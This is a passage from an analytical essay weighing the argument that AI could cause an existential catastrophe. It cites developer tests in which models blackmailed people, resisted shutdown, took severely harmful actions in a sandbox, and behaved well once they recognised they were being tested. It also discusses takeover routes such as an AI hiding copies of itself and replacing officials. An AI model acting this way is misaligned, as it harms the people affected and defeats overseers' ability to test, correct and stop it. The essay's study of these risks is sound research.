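Developers have corrected some faults by training models differently. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have not blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's tests. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning has also become less common in successive models, and more training exercises aimed at good behaviour reduced it further. In Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, Anthropic says that current training methods can probably fix these particular faults. But it calls the incidents "valuable warning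 shots" and says that making extremely powerful models reliably safe is an unsolved problem.

The disappearance of blackmail is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because a model may behave well only because it recognizes a test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 4.5, according to which the model often said that it was in a test. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency, and it chose not to publish them in full. The simulation of the Mythos 5 incident has a related problem, because the newer models took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

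A model can pass every test and still misbehave on rare occasions. If it misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. At a million runs a day, that would mean up to 3,000 incidents daily. People can accept such a rate when the failure is a badly written program, because someone can repair it afterwards.

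People also have to notice a fault before they can correct it. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. One of the four break-ins happened in January, but the company did not discover it until August. It then searched about 481 million records for others. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

However, nothing in these incidents suggests that a model prevented its developer from retraining it, and Anthropic was able to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The second half of step 4, that people could not correct such systems, is therefore false of existing ones in the most basic sense. Defenders of the argument expect this, since they think a system would resist only once it was capable enough to succeed. The evidence shows that correction works on systems that don't resist it, though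 slowly and incompletely.

### Telling a fault from a conflict

A reckless system and a system with hostile aims can take the same action, so more incidents of the same kind will not show whether AI systems have hostile aims. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the conditions and seeing how the behaviour changes.

| What researchers change | If it is a fixable fault | If the system has a conflicting aim |
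|---|---|---|
| They add an honest way to finish the task | The misbehaviour mostly stops | It continues |
| They state clearly that an action is forbidden | The system stops or asks | It continues, or hides what it is doing |
| They replace the task with an unrelated one | The misbehaviour changes with the task | The system works toward the same unassigned result |
| They make the misbehaviour costly to the task | The system gives it up | It does the task worse to get what it wants |
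| They retrain the system | The repair also works in new situations | The behaviour returns when the system takes the situation to be real |

By these tests, Opus 4.7 had a fault, because it attacked much less often when it had evidence that nobody had authorized the attack. The models in Palisade's first experiment probably had one too, because clearer instructions ended their resistance. Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It kept going despite a good deal of evidence but stopped when the evidence was beyond doubt, and it never worked toward anything except its assignment.

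The fourth row is the most informative, because recklessness in pursuing a task can't explain why a system would sacrifice that task. Suppose a model repeatedly did worse on unrelated assignments to keep a copy of itself running, although nobody had asked it to. Researchers would have to check that it was not following a story in its instructions, as in the blackmail test, by repeating the experiment without any text about rebellious machines. If the behaviour persisted and returned after retraining, that would be strong evidence of the conflict that step 4 predicts.

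Evidence against step 4 would have to come from several generations of models. Each generation would need to be more capable than the last and do longer tasks with more freedom, yet misbehave less often in real work, where there is no test to recognize. Independent investigators would need access to the records, since a developer that finds fewer incidents may only be looking less carefully. Fixes would also have to carry over to problems outside the models' training. If the old faults returned with every new kind of task, developers would be correcting particular actions without changing the aims behind them.

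## Whether losing control would be an existential catastrophe

Step 5 is the claim that a loss of control would be permanent and could end humanity or its freedom. This doesn't follow from step 4. Knight Capital lost control of its trading software in 2012, but only for 45 minutes. Defenders of the argument therefore have to explain why nobody would ever regain control.

### From one system to all of humanity

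*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three permanent outcomes that people often treat as one: extinction, irreversible collapse, and disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no real say over the future. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, since civilization can survive a global disaster and millions of people can survive a collapse. The table applies the same approach to loss of control.

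| Stage | What has happened | What the argument must add |
|---|---|---|
| One system | People can't correct or stop a particular AI system that matters to them | A reason why correction fails (step 4) |
| Many systems | The same is true of systems that run much of the economy, the government or the armed forces | A way for the failure to spread, such as copying, or a flaw that many systems share |
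| Permanent loss | People have no realistic way to regain control, now or later | A reason why every way back stays closed |
| Extinction | Nobody is left alive | A cause of death that reaches everyone, including people in remote places |

The claim of permanence in the third row is the hardest to support, because however long a society has gone without recovering, it may still recover later. Defenders need to identify something that would keep preventing recovery, and AI control itself could do so. Human dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the army mutinied or a foreign power invaded. An AI would not age, could replace disobedient officials with copies of itself, and would face no foreign power if it controlled the whole world. Permanent control is therefore more plausible for an AI than for any human ruler, although a rival AI or a fault in its own software might still bring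 it down.

Even a permanent loss of control would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Suppose an AI ended war and disease and let people live as they liked, but nobody could ever replace it. Carlsmith gave a 95% chance that a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, which allows for exceptions such as this one. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that whether a loss of control would be catastrophic depends partly on a value judgment about which kinds of influence matter.

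They also give a formula for the total risk. Let p be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and q the chance that humanity then avoids all three permanent outcomes. Let g be the chance of reaching a permanent outcome without any such catastrophe. The total is

p(1 − q) + g.

If p is 10%, q is 90% and g is 3%, the total is 4%. These figures are invented, but they show why g matters. Better disaster planning that raised q to 99% would only reduce the total to 3.1%, because it would do nothing about a loss of control that involved no disaster.

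### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of the last stage. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team studied whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They expected to find that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and dispersed.

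Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. Even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors, though the team could not rule out extinction in every case it examined. It concluded that an AI would need all four of the following to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support after society began to collapse.

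The first condition conflicts with the usual argument, in which people die as a side effect of an AI pursuing some other aim. Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. But the team studied known dangers, whereas the side effects MIRI describes come from technology that a superintelligence would have to invent. The study is therefore better evidence about an AI that uses familiar means than about one that develops new ones. The fourth condition applies more widely, since an AI that still needs people to supply its chips and electricity can't kill them without losing both.

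A contributor to the forum discussion *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in permanent control would be in no hurry. It would have billions of years to carry out any plan. The reply is correct, but it takes permanence for granted. Suppose that each year people have a chance r of regaining control and a chance e of dying out. The chance that they regain control first is

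r/(r + e).

If r is 1% and e is 0.1%, that is about 91%. Even a tiny yearly danger would eventually make extinction certain, but only if r is zero and the danger never fades. It would fade if the AI settled on keeping people alive.

Mathematical models may be unable to settle the question. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They ask what a model would have to include to test the usual argument for this hypothesis, which combines badly specified goals with instrumental convergence. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

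Kovarik and colleagues compare modelling extinction from AI to testing whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test that. Likewise, a model of extinction needs a world in which an agent can dismantle almost anything, including people, and can evade restrictions, for instance by copying itself. But to prove anything with the model, experts must also be able to work out the agent's best strategy. They can do this for some versions of poker, but perhaps not for a world this complicated. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger, if it exists, might be "invisible to current scientific methods".

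Sienicki and Sienicki suggest testing parts of the path instead. Researchers can measure how often people detect a specified kind of dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how well essential services recover from a disruption caused by AI. Such tests would show which defences are weak, though recovery from a local failure is weak evidence about recovery from a global one.

### Losing influence without a takeover

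People could also lose control without any machine resisting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions have always needed people to do the work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and the institutions may drift away from what people want.

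In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. Companies make what people want largely because people earn money to spend. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while workers' share fell from 60% to 6%. Workers would earn as much in total as before, so they might not notice any hardship, but their weight in the economy would be a tenth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

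States that depend on their citizens' taxes and military service have a similar reason to educate them and listen to them. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order, but machines could replace them. In culture, too, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

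A healthy institution might not be able to restrain the others. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

This could happen without a hostile machine. Each company replaces its staff because its competitors do, each government automates because its rivals do, and every AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. In place of the usual step 4, the argument therefore requires only the claim that people could not correct the overall result, because any company or country that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals. It still requires much of step 2, since institutions would continue to need people if people remained better at enough of the work.

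The weakest part of Kulveit and colleagues' case is the claim that the loss of control would be global and permanent. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments compete for their votes, so people can keep political power after their work is no longer needed. But working people still staff the courts and police forces that protect pensioners' rights, and nobody knows how long such rights would last if machines did those jobs too.

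### Strikes, riots and rival countries

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this treat people as onlookers. They include only feedbacks that make matters worse, but people who are losing their jobs or influence also organize and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, demanding rules on the use of AI. The workers whom AI now threatens include skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies' use of AI more tightly, so a uniform loss of control across the world is unlikely.

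The historical examples give only limited support, since Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect. And strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI would remove that need. Resistance would have to come early, while employers still needed people's labor.

Differences between countries are a better reason for hope, because a country that kept people in charge could show others how to do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect such countries to fall behind. How far they fell behind would depend on how much keeping people in charge slowed their growth. If such a country grew by 3% a year and an equally rich rival grew by 5%, the rival's economy would be about 2.6 times as large after 50 years. If the rival grew by 3.1%, its economy would be only about 5% larger, and few countries would give up self-government for so small a gain.

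The expectation of superhuman AI might cause severe conflict before such AI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". A bank can fail in a similar way, when its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Such conflict makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but a society fighting violently over AI might also be worse at making AI safe.

### Distraction, frailty and checkpoints

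Other critics think it is a mistake to treat AI as a threat to survival. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate three of these critics' arguments, mostly from the press and blogs, as numbered premises. The paper uses "existential risk" mainly to mean the risk of extinction.

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence over policy, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to future AI and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In September 2024 California's governor signed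 laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

A few examples can't show that distraction never happens. But even if it does, that is an argument about priorities and doesn't make the danger any smaller. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes a better case for putting other harms first. It accepts that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous, but recommends spending most of a limited budget on more urgent problems because such AI seemed remote. In July 2025, it said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of an ordinary human technician. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced its automated research intern. The present harms are still urgent, but the assumption that there was plenty of time has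 not held up.

The human frailty argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as greed, carelessness and ignorance. On this view, people already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so they hardly need to study AI takeovers as well. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if "frailty" covers every mistake anyone could make, the premise is true but uninformative. If it means something narrower, the premise has exceptions. For example, several research groups might each act sensibly and still create a danger when their results are combined. People also can't tell which failings matter most without studying the disasters those failings could cause. Similarly, an air crash may begin with a mechanic's mistake, but engineers still need to know how the wing failed.

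The checkpoints argument is that people would have several chances to prevent a catastrophe, so it bears most directly on step 5. They could decide not to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, keep weapons out of its reach, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances are poor, because a superintelligence could get resources and access by trading, persuading and hacking, and could hide copies of itself. The first chance is better, but people would have to recognize the danger and agree to stop. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading AI company paused.

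Swoboda and colleagues dismiss the later checkpoints too quickly. They infer from the definition of superintelligence that it could obtain whatever it lacked, which assumes most of step 3. Vermeer's fourth condition suggests that AI would still need people for a period. Some critics go further and say that a superintelligence would preserve humanity for the same reason people preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. But dependence protects people's lives better than their freedom, because an AI could control the people it needed, as farmers control the cattle they depend on.

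A checkpoint also helps only if people notice it. In gradual disempowerment, each company decides whether to automate its own jobs, without anyone deciding to automate the whole economy. By the time the combined effect is alarming, reversing it may be very expensive.

### How governments have used the argument

Politicians began to repeat the warning in 2023. That year hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", and Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, used its words at the United Nations. In January 2024 the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke of an "existential threat". Policymakers then moved away from the subject at the 2025 Paris summit, according to Brookings.

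In November 2026, Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

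Treating AI as a security problem can make governments act faster, but the effect depends on whether they aim to protect their own state or humankind, a distinction Sears draws. A government that thinks mainly of its own state may conclude that it has to build the most powerful AI before its rivals do, which would increase the danger to everyone. Swoboda and colleagues cite a complaint from Thorstad, who worries that talk of existential risk makes an AI arms race worse.

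In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI, even though nobody knows how likely extinction is. They base this duty on the precautionary principle and human rights law together. Under the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible. Under human rights law, states must actively protect life as well as refrain from taking it. The European Union's AI Act requires ways to switch certain systems off safely, but neither it nor the Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty directly addresses extinction.

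Lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. The principle also doesn't determine how strict the rules should be. Vermeer considers the principle and rejects shutting down AI, because people highly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. A duty to regulate is compatible with this view, since governments can require tests and impose limits without banning the technology. But the legal case depends heavily on step 5, because precaution is most compelling when nobody can undo the harm.

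### Who gains from the warning

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX urged a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines, and talk of extinction was "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms people already knew about. The people who profit from AI are also likely to profit from investment in AI safety. Lennard sets aside whether the executives believe their own warnings, since the effect is the same either way.

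In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects more to how the debate is framed than to anyone's estimate of the risk. He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its engineers as geniuses whose work outsiders can't understand, and technical progress as something like a law of nature. Journalists then assume that the people who build AI must know best. This hides that people choose to build AI and could choose otherwise.

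In October, Alexander replied to the claim that the warnings are a corporate plot by arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites the 2024 survey of researchers and the examples of Hinton and Bengio. By contrast, LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Some people have given warnings even though they stood to lose by it. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million.

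Alexander also shows that some executives held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei debated superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, an adviser Amodei had hired at OpenAI proposed a coalition of AI developers to prevent an arms race. The adviser recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the coalition would help OpenAI raise money. That is hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings began as a way to attract investors.

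This answers the charge of insincerity well, but it doesn't answer Lennard or Ball. A sincere warning can still be convenient, and believing it doesn't stop people from presenting their own decisions as inevitable. Ball's point about choice is compatible with the five-step argument, since Yudkowsky and Soares want people to choose not to build superintelligence.

A motive for making a claim does not settle whether the claim is true. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence of either danger or safety, and someone who put the risk at 10% before hearing it should still put it at 10%. If the company would instead warn in 90% of cases where the danger was real and in 30% of cases where it was not, the warning should raise that estimate to 25%, even though the company often warns for selfish reasons. The same reasoning applies to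 reassurance. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. LeCun also has a company to protect, but that does not weaken his arguments about brakes and police machines.
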